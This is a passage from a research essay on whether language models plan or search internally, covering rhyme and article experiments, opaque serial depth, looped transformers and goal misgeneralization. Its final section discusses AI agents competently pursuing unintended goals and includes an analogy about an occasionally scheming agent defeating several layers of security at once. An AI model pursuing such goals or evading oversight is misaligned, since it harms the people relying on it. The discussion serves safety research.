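In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories, where myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. But preparing information for later use isn't the same as predicting a later word. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they measured whether each feature mainly affects the next token or later ones. When they trained linear predictors of tokens further ahead, the predictors tended to rely less on features with delayed effects than on those with immediate effects.

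A probe that can read a future word may therefore be detecting features that the model computed to predict the next word and that also happen to carry information about later ones. Still, these results are averages over many kinds of text, and a mechanism that matters only at the ends of rhyming lines would hardly affect them.

### Planning to say "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to decode a future word isn't enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no plan. They set two conditions for latent planning:

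1. The model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later. They call this forward planning.
2. The same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. They call this backward planning.

The second condition excludes some cases that look like planning. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" for any capital, so the representation probably doesn't affect that word.

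The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model has to represent "accountant" before it writes the article. They traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" when it was correct, which is easy because "a" is more common. Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always wrote "a".

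In the largest of the five models, the description of the job activates features for "accountant" while the model is still processing "is". Those features then activate others that promote "an". When the researchers set the "accountant" features to zero in cases the models had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose substantially, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

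The feature's benefit depends mostly on intermediate features. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature might instead promote both "accountant" and "an" directly because the two words have similar vectors. They boosted the feature while freezing all the others, which left only its direct effect, and most of the benefit disappeared.

It's also possible that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit that takes several tokens to write. The researchers argue against this using prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the answer is 1. It is harder to see "is 1 dog left" as one unit. The smaller models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their difficulty wasn't the arithmetic.

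This satisfies both conditions, but the plan reaches only one word beyond the word it influences.

### Longer plans in open models

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but its circuits looked mostly like improvisation, with little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" made the model attend to the end of the first line, and features for the rhyming sound then carried over into the second.

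To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so they met the first condition. The intervention also changed words in the middle of the second line. To check whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and changed versions of that line, then had the model complete each while still pushing it towards the new sound. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme from either version.

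The researchers found some planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted features like this in ordinary stories, larger models more often adapted the surrounding phrase to fit the word. These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the result depended on how strongly they were boosted. Even the larger models therefore seldom planned a whole line ahead.

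Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism that is present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For two rhyme sounds, they averaged the activations at the end of lines with each sound and took the difference,

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old}}),$$

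then added $s$ to the model's activation at a single token. In one example, Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

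The study tested whether the second line prepares for its ending by deleting the first line and the final word, then having the model complete what was left. Every model produced a word with the intended sound more often than chance. After steering, the rate for the new sound was close to the normal rate, which suggests that the rhyme influences the words before it.

The apparent conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result may come from a difference between the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could use only the words of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which already pushed the model strongly toward the new sound. Wording that slightly prepared for that sound could matter in the first test but make no visible difference in the second.

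The steering result is also weaker evidence of a plan than it appears. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing its representation would change the rhyme even in a model that used that word only when it reached the end of the second line. The changes in the words before the rhyme are more informative. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme information forward. In four examples, copying just these heads' steered activations reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect on the next word. But the heads usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

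### Is the rhyme stored at the line break?

Evidence from the line break is harder to explain as the model attending to earlier words when it picks the rhyme. The line break has no sound, so if changing the model's activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have stored something at that position and used it later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes can decode at this position with what the model uses, in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

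Their probes predicted the word that would end the second line, typically about eight tokens later. Accuracy was much higher at the line break than at the first word of the second line. This advantage grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In the other two families, only the larger models showed a clear advantage. On general text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal doesn't appear in all text.

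The researchers then used activation patching. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one into the other. A patch succeeded if the second line rhymed with the first line that supplied the activations. The table gives the success rates when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
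|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the models that Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Patching a single layer there redirected at most 63 per cent of its outputs, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 48 to 78 per cent because the test used only five pairs of lines. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break started to work, as though the model had moved the information from the word to the line break. Five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer, and changing only the information passing through them redirected 57 per cent of the outputs.

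Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also had readable rhyme information at the line break, but they continued to rely on the last word of the first line. The line break may contain the rhyme simply because attention gathers information from nearby words.

It isn't clear what makes Gemma-3-27B different. The comma and the line break are separate tokens in the Gemma models but a single token in Qwen and Llama, which might affect where a model stores the rhyme. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also have separate tokens and show no effect. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and also in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, so the mechanism doesn't require 27 billion parameters.

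In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for such planning in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin injected a word such as "around" at the line break, the models often wrote it immediately. In one set-up, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, and a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out". The rhyme at the end of the line was unaffected.

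These injections relied on features that directly promote a particular word, so they could have missed a plan stored in another form. Jacopin therefore patched Gemma 2 2B at every layer with the entire line-break activation from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch. Jacopin describes Lindsey and colleagues' result as "not recovered" in small models rather than refuted.

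### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure and where they intervene. Ma and Rui's probing results alone would suggest that large models in all three families prepare a rhyme at the line break, but their patching results support this for only one model. Both results can be correct, because a model may not use information that a probe can read.

Researchers also use interventions to test different claims. Ma and Rui counted rhymes at the end of the line, which addresses Hanna and Ameisen's first condition. They didn't test whether the stored rhyme shapes the words before it, so their result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't establish backward planning by itself. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter standard: the representation of a future token must influence all the tokens leading up to it. The two heads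 in Gemma 2 9B might not meet that standard, since they matter mostly near the end.

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task, so we shouldn't expect it to have one fixed planning distance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared how much information a model's internal state contains about its future output on different tasks. When models generated strings from an artificial grammar, the state was mainly related to the next few tokens. In path-finding, it also contained a good deal of information about later steps.

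Finally, researchers may fail to find a plan because their tools are limited. Lindsey and colleagues used a network with 30 million features, trained on Anthropic's own model. Researchers working with open models have had much smaller sets of features, and they could miss a plan spread over many of them. Patching whole activations avoids this problem, which makes the negative results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B more convincing. But those results concern the line break, and a plan could form at a later word.

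### Does latent planning grow with model size?

The evidence mostly suggests that planning increases with model size, though not at a steady rate. In larger models, Wu and colleagues found more pre-caching, Ma and Rui found stronger probe signals, and Hanna and Ameisen found better use of "an". Maar and colleagues found that their planning measures generally rose with size and were higher in models trained to follow instructions than in base models.

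Size alone doesn't predict which mechanism a model uses. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but, unlike Gemma, doesn't use the rhyme at the line break. Forward planning seems to develop before backward planning. In the Qwen-3 models, the ability to aim for a rhyme improved faster than the ability to prepare the line for it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own way of preparing for the planned word. The circuit that selects "an" would not help a model write a line of verse. Similarly, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when a model answers questions. Small models may have easier ways to reduce their loss and learn to plan only after exhausting them.

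Ordinary training also shields the model from the consequences of failing to plan, as it did in the star-graph task. If the model predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway. When the model writes its own text, it has to continue from "a" and may need a different noun, such as "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, though they didn't test this.

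### One planned word and many possible plans

Claim 1, that a future step can be decoded, holds for rhymes in many of the larger models. There is good causal evidence for Claim 2, that the model uses the future step, in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in the Qwen-3 models that choose "an" because "accountant" is to follow. Gemma-3-27B also uses a stored rhyme, though the evidence is as much for a stored sound as for a particular word.

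Researchers in this area call these results planning, but Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions don't require a model to compare alternative plans. A model can represent "accountant" and choose "an" to fit it without evaluating any other noun.

The carrot poem comes closest to claim 3, because features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and the model could switch to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". But the sound of "grab it" might activate both words by association, with the model using whichever is more active. Comparing plans would involve information about the line each word leads to. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly points out that signals for continuations a model doesn't choose may come from working out the consequences of each option, but may also come from stored relations or from the decoder that researchers trained to find them.

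The injection of "green" resembles a small part of claim 5, since the model could write towards a word the researchers had chosen. So the machinery for composing a line is somewhat retargetable. The experiment doesn't show how the model selects a target in the first place, and none of these studies finds that the model evaluates whole lines internally, as claim 4 would require.

A more direct test could use a first line that allows two good rhymes. Researchers would leave the model's features for both rhyming words unchanged and alter only what it represents about the line leading to one of them, for instance by making that line contradict the first. If the model then switched to the other rhyme before writing any of the second line, its choice would depend on the line leading to each word.

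## How far do results on small tasks extend to frontier models?

Detailed evidence about search inside networks comes mostly from models that are much smaller and more specialised than frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Frontier models have more parameters and layers, learn from far more varied data, go through reinforcement learning on long tasks, and usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Each difference could make search more or less likely, and may affect search within a forward pass differently from search in written reasoning.

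### Size and depth

The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied has 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters. Gemma-3-27B, which stores a rhyme at the line break, has 62 layers and 27 billion parameters, about ten times as many layers and more than 20,000 times as many parameters. Companies rarely publish such figures for frontier models. However, the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (2023).

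Models have grown much more in width than in depth. A wider network can hold more candidates and evaluate them in parallel, which loosens the memory limit in Vendrov's argument against inner search. The limit on sequential steps, which depends on depth, has hardly changed. Greater size should therefore make it easier to compare many short plans within a forward pass, but it should help less with long ones.

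Even so, limited depth may rule out less than it seems. The same essay quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts in circuit complexity what a limit on depth implies. They agreed that a limit has to be very low before it excludes much. Ma and Sojoudi's formula for path-finding supports this view, since it implies that a transformer with 22 layers could in principle look more than 500,000 steps ahead. But a network that could look that far ahead may not learn to. Saparov and colleagues found that bigger networks didn't consistently learn their path-finding task with less training.

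Larger models can also hold more heuristics, though a frontier model has to divide its capacity among far more tasks than Othello-GPT does. The evidence from larger models is mixed. The work on rhymes and articles suggested that latent planning mostly increases with size. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested models that make a decision in one forward pass and found that all of them made most of their errors on questions that need reasoning. Models with 27 billion parameters answered 62 to 70 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 53 to 60 per cent for models with 4 or 9 billion. Better guessing could explain this gain as easily as internal search could.

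### Variety of training data

In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, a network has to handle $N$ kinds of situation, training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, and building in $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$ of them. The effect of adding a little more search is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\left(\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right) = 1 - \frac{f'(x)}{N}.$$

A little more search is worthwhile as long as the extra training it takes, $f'(x)$, is less than $N$. This condition doesn't depend on the total budget $P$. On this model, training for longer on the same kinds of problem doesn't change the threshold at which search becomes worthwhile, but adding new kinds of problem does. Frontier models train on a huge variety of problems, so the argument gives much more reason to expect search in them than in Othello-GPT.

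But the model assumes that each situation needs its own policy. In ordinary text, the same grammar rules and facts help in millions of situations, so the effective $N$ could be far smaller than the number of different documents.

Experiments with small networks also suggest that varied training data can either encourage or discourage reliance on heuristics. Ye and colleagues found that a network learned a heuristic when trained on connectivity problems too hard for it to solve exactly. Ordinary text contains many such problems, such as when a textbook gives the result of a long calculation without the steps. But Xu and colleagues suggested that a mixture of easy and hard problems helps a network extend a method one step at a time, and ordinary text contains that mixture too. It is hard to say which effect is stronger at the scale of a frontier model.

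### How written reasoning removes the limit on steps

Written reasoning changes the picture much more than size does. A language model produces one token per forward pass, and the next pass takes that token as input at the bottom of the network. As *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out, generating $m$ tokens takes $m$ forward passes in sequence. If a model has 60 layers and writes 2,000 tokens, a chain of computation can run through as many as

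$$60 \times 2{,}000 = 120{,}000$$

layers. Without the written tokens, no chain is longer than 60. Later positions can read earlier activations through attention, but this information still moves only upward through the layers. A written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, where every layer can work on it again.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a measure based on this difference. Opaque serial depth, a term from researchers at Google DeepMind, is the length of the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as written text. By this measure, a model that writes for hours has the same depth as one that answers immediately, although it can carry out a far longer computation overall.

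Suppose a model is asked to make 24 from the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8. It might first write 6 × 5 = 30, 30 − 8 = 22 and 22 + 3 = 25. It then writes that 25 is wrong and starts again with 8 × 3 = 24, 6 − 5 = 1 and 24 × 1 = 24. It stops because it has reached 24.

Each line needs only a small calculation, a comparison, or a guess about which pair of numbers looks promising. Heuristics like those in the arithmetic studies could produce all of these. Over several lines, though, the model proposes candidate solutions, tests them against a target and drops the one that fails. If the prompt had asked for 25, the same procedure would have stopped after the first attempt, so it has some of the flexibility of general search. A model can therefore search in writing even if every forward pass is a bag of heuristics.

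### Do reasoning traces contain search?

Several studies have looked for this pattern in what models write. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) converted long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and other reasoning models into trees, and labelled each thought that revises or corrects an earlier one. The problems included mathematics and programming. In a maths answer from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, the tree reaches deeper steps through repeated backtracking.

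*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found backtracking, with models often returning to the same logical points, but the traces varied in structure. When an attempt failed, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tried a different approach to the whole problem instead of going back to one step and branching from there. The paper does not claim that any of these models runs a tree search when it answers. It suggests that the developers probably used examples of search in training, and that the output resembles them.

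This caution is reasonable, because text can read like a search without being one. A model could produce "that doesn't work" as a learned pattern after its answer is already determined. Much as with probes, the trace shows that several candidates are present, but not that the answer depends on comparing them.

Backtracking does not guarantee an effective search either. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) trained models on written records of searches, most of them depth-first. The models learned the weaknesses of the search strategy in those records and wrote far more than they needed to. Training on a mixture of strategies helped, as did leaving a step out of each record so that the model had to work it out internally. The benefit of omitting a step suggests that a model can combine written search with a little unwritten computation, and does better when it doesn't write out everything.

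### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches the company's reasoning models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This is to be expected, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, unlike in next-token training, and its reward depends on how the task turns out. If it misses an early mistake in a task with hundreds of steps, it can lose the whole reward.

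That is a strong reason to expect more search in the text a model writes. It is less clear whether the same training produces more search within a forward pass. *What Can't Jev Decide?* compared one-pass models built on ordinary language models with versions built on models trained to reason. On realistic tasks, the two 4-billion-parameter versions scored 87.2 and 87.4 per cent, and both 9-billion-parameter versions scored 90.1 per cent. The paper concludes that a model uses its learned reasoning when it generates tokens but not when it answers in one pass. But these models are small, and their training may have little in common with months of reinforcement learning on long tasks.

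Reinforcement learning could even reduce the amount of search. A model that has found a good method by written trial and error may learn to start with that method next time, much as Leela's network learned from the results of searches without being given the searches themselves. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compared the reasoning of several frontier models and found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra, which settled on a correct line of reasoning earlier than other models, did elementary steps internally and wrote out only the crucial ones. Because OpenAI hides Astra's own reasoning, the study used a substitute, which on open models led to about the same performance as the original reasoning.

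This result could mean that Astra searches in its activations before it writes, or that its first guesses are good enough that it needs to search less. A chess grandmaster who considers two moves where a club player considers ten isn't necessarily considering the other eight unconsciously.

### What frontier models can do without writing

Preventing a model from writing out its reasoning is a kind of ablation that shows how much the writing contributes. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. The model solved 45 per cent when it had to answer immediately and 90.6 per cent when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

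The same study gave the model meaningless text, such as a count from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. This raised the score from 45 to 51 per cent, and a count to 3,000 did no better. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but its wording is fixed in advance, so it can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. That probably explains much of the gap between 51 and 90.6 per cent. The small gain from filler may come entirely from better arithmetic, as the study acknowledges.

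Among the sample problems, Opus 4.5 correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which a standard formula gives directly. It failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, where the obvious method is to check each candidate. Two problems are too few to support a conclusion, but sorting a larger set by whether the obvious method is a formula or a search, then comparing accuracy, would be a simple way to test whether a model can search without writing out its steps.

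More recent models do better. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition problems without written reasoning, measuring each problem's difficulty by the time people need to solve it. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra fails half the time on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data.

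To avoid that problem, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts for an informal test and gave each model at least 20 attempts at each one. Four of the prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. An airport is named after the inventor, and the four prompts differ in how much the model has to work out to identify that airport.

| What the question says about the airport | Astra | Sol |
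|---|---|---|
| It serves Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| It serves the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage at most roughly four or five steps of this kind when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Neither model ever decoded a message in an unfamiliar cipher from a single worked example. Subramani also points out that Astra gets questions wrong that people who know the facts could answer in under two minutes, so the 30-minute figure doesn't apply to other kinds of problem.

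Astra can evidently carry out more steps in sequence without writing them down. This makes internal search more feasible, but most of these questions involve a chain of facts with no alternatives to weigh. The Danube question comes closest to requiring a comparison, since the river passes through four capitals and the model has to pick the one farthest downstream. But the model might recall the answer, and comparing the locations of cities is different from comparing plans.

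### Reasoning in activations

Astra may have improved because of its architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. Looped transformers, which also reuse their layers, had already done well on small path-finding problems. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that the small model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs a stack of 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 layers of computation without extra weights.

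Subramani suggests that looping may help with chains of facts even when the total depth hardly changes. Suppose a model identifies the city as Belgrade in layer 30, but the weights that link Belgrade to its airport are in layer 10. An ordinary transformer can't return to layer 10 within the same pass, so it needs a second copy of the fact in a later layer. A looped transformer can use layer 10 again on its next loop. The hypothesis is plausible, but comparing Astra with Sol can't confirm it because the two models differ in other ways.

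Looping could in principle allow much deeper computation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from Pachocki's statement that Astra uses three or four loops. The published models it surveys use fewer loops as they get larger. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and can run 64. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, uses two. A small number of loops may be the best use of computing power at present, but that could change.

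Huginn's many loops make it a good place to look for search. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, read its answers as they developed. The model has two initial layers $P$, a block $R$ of four layers that it runs repeatedly, and a final part $C$ that turns the result into probabilities:

$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \operatorname{softmax}(C(h_i)).$$

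Huginn's developers varied the number of loops during training, so $C$ can read the state after any loop. Each $p_i$ is the answer the model would give if it stopped after loop $i$, so no separate probe is needed.

Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, shuffled the options 25 times per question, and ran 30 loops each time. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and finally switched to "echinoderm". In 32 per cent of cases, the model held one answer for at least three loops and later replaced it with another. In 72 per cent of those cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model's probabilities kept changing for 54 per cent more loops when the wrong options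 were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

Cui and Ye call this search and backtracking. The model does represent several candidates, and it often recovers from a superficial first choice. But the 72 per cent is a little less striking than they suggest, because they compare it with a chance rate of 25 per cent. Their breakdown covers only the three wrong options, so a third would be a fairer comparison. The new answer was correct in only 52 per cent of cases. Accuracy was 34 per cent higher when the model changed its answer than when it didn't, but those cases may have involved different questions, so the change may not explain the difference.

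A more basic difficulty is that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board shows similar reversals from layer to layer, which researchers took as a sign that the model uses many fallible rules. A model that slowly adds up evidence would also take longer on plausible options and would not settle on an answer when no option was right, as Huginn did. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to intervene, for example by altering what the model has computed about the leading option halfway through and checking whether it switches to the runner-up.

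In a related design called continuous thought, the model feeds an activation vector back in as its next input instead of writing a word. This gives it the extra sequential steps of written reasoning but leaves no text to read. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes a method for finding these unwritten steps. The method lists the intermediate results of a known solution, translates each vector into the words it most resembles, and checks whether the intermediate results appear in a workable order. It also accepts alternative correct solutions, but it looks only for steps that lead to the right answer. It could therefore show that a model works through a solution, but not whether the model evaluated and rejected another.

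### A forecast that failed

Some people took the evidence for heuristics to imply limits on what transformers can do. They reasoned that if transformers mainly recognise patterns, these models need to see many versions of a problem before they can solve it, and will do worse than people on problems that are really new. The critic of the chess results considered this a key question in judging whether language models could reach human ability without further algorithmic breakthroughs.

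In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No training data contained a proof to imitate, and the forecast was wrong.

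It is harder to say which part of the reasoning failed. Large networks may do more than recognise patterns within a forward pass, or they may only recognise patterns but achieve much more than expected once they can write down their attempts and build on them. The critic had anticipated the second possibility, noting that the chess results might not transfer to language models because these aren't limited to one forward pass. The original forecast could also be defended by counting reinforcement learning on written reasoning as one of the "breakthroughs", but then it would imply little about what networks built from heuristics can do.

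We can't tell from the proof where the search took place either. The work used written reasoning, and a computer checked the steps. A proof checker rejects an invalid step however the model came up with it, so a model can propose steps by pattern recognition, see which ones fail and try again. Much of the evaluation then happens outside the network, as it does when AlphaZero's hand-written search examines the moves its network suggests. The combined system plainly searches, but there could be a great deal of search inside each forward pass or none.

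### How much of a frontier model can anyone explain?

Researchers could settle the matter by looking inside the model if they could explain enough of what they found. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They say methods for explaining models have improved more slowly than the models' capabilities, and that the gap may widen as models grow and develop kinds of reasoning that researchers can't yet trace.

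Researchers have been able to extract features from models with billions of parameters since about 2024. But a list of features does not show how the model combines them, which is what the dispute about search depends on. Researchers have traced competing plans to the weights that create them in only one network discussed here, the Sokoban network, which has 1.29 million parameters, and that account still has gaps.

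Researchers can explain much less of what large models compute. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was never Anthropic's most capable model. Even those accounts typically cover only a few words of output and leave out part of the computation. A frontier model working on a hard problem may write many thousands of tokens, each with its own forward pass. If researchers haven't found a search procedure in such a model, it may be mainly because they have examined so little of it.

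## Can a network without search still pursue the wrong goal?

A network that doesn't search isn't an inner optimizer, but it may still be unsafe, because heuristics alone might lead it to competently pursue a goal its developers never intended.

### A lander that steers towards red ground

Matthew Barnett gives an example in *Malign generalization without internal search*. An agent controls a lunar lander and earns a reward for touching down on a landing pad. Two flags mark out each pad, but in training every pad also happens to be red. The agent could learn these rules:

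| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The agent checks where the red ground is, applies the matching rule and checks again. It never compares plans or scores outcomes. If it later encounters a blue landing pad and a red crater, it will steer skilfully into the crater. Barnett points out that the agent locates the red ground correctly, so it isn't wrong about the terrain. Better information therefore wouldn't fix the problem.

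Evan Hubinger accepted that simple agents could fail like this, but he thought capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization. He was "pretty uncertain about that". Barnett answers this kind of doubt by describing a more capable agent with the same outer structure. Its rules choose among subroutines, some of which can prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. If a rule responds to the wrong feature of the situation, the agent will do the wrong thing very competently.

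One commenter objected that computing the fastest route to Paris involves search. Barnett agreed, but said that the failure comes from the rules that call the search subroutine, not from the search itself. This is a fair reply, but it narrows what the example shows, because neither of Barnett's agents is both powerful and free of search. The simple lander has no search but can do very little, and the powerful agent contains plenty of search.

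Hubinger said he would describe the powerful agent as an ordinary optimizer whose objective depends on the situation, and he expected that interpretability tools could be used to find such an objective. Barnett replied that you can invent an objective for anything, even a calculator, and that a tool built to find one well-defined objective would fail on this agent. Rohin Shah generally agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could follow heuristics instead of searching, but noted that the post had not convinced people with different intuitions.

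### Do people fit the definition?

Barnett argued earlier, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, that people don't meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer. People usually consider at most three or four alternatives when making a decision, after heuristics have already ruled out most of the options. Barnett also doubted that any part of the brain holds an explicit objective. Yet people can be dangerous, so a system needn't be a mesa-optimizer to be dangerous.

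Barnett preferred to talk about "malign generalization", in which a system trained for one objective produces a result so bad in deployment that its developers would rather it had failed completely. Shah strongly agreed. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the original sense, but still expected malign generalization to affect them. Shah added that the two had discussed the subject just before Barnett wrote the post, so his agreement wasn't independent support.

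Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that people who plan a terrorist attack surely do search for plans that serve a goal. A different commenter developed this point with three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol never plans to escape but would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on an escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90 per cent of the time, Carol's chance of finding them all open is

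$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. Bob can arrange for all five to fail together, so from the guards' point of view Bob is much more like Alice.

The prisoners example seems to show that a network that relies on heuristics nearly all the time could still be dangerous because it occasionally searches. Shah didn't dispute this, but said that the definition affects which remedies people try. Someone who takes the definition literally might build a tool to find the objective in a network's weights, which probably wouldn't work on a system like Bob.

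One of Hubinger's co-authors was willing to drop the claim that dangerous agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the criterion that training used to select it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, defines the problem without Hubinger and colleagues' assumptions about internal structure, so researchers can study it without first settling how a network works.

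### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments on this failure. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

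Every level ends in a wall, so an agent that runs to the end could be heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, the experimenters made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going.

This agent had two outputs, one that chose its actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest just before the wall and didn't change noticeably when a coin was present. The agent's actions didn't follow the estimate, and neither output tracked the coin. Someone who found the reward estimate inside the network and took it for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

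In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Barnett suggests that a network could do this by following a wall until a key comes into view and then moving towards it.

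Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, but that their work doesn't address whether their agents are mesa-optimizers. Running right and jumping over obstacles doesn't seem to require comparing plans, so CoinRun is a plausible case of a wrong goal without search. Nobody has shown that the network has no search, however.

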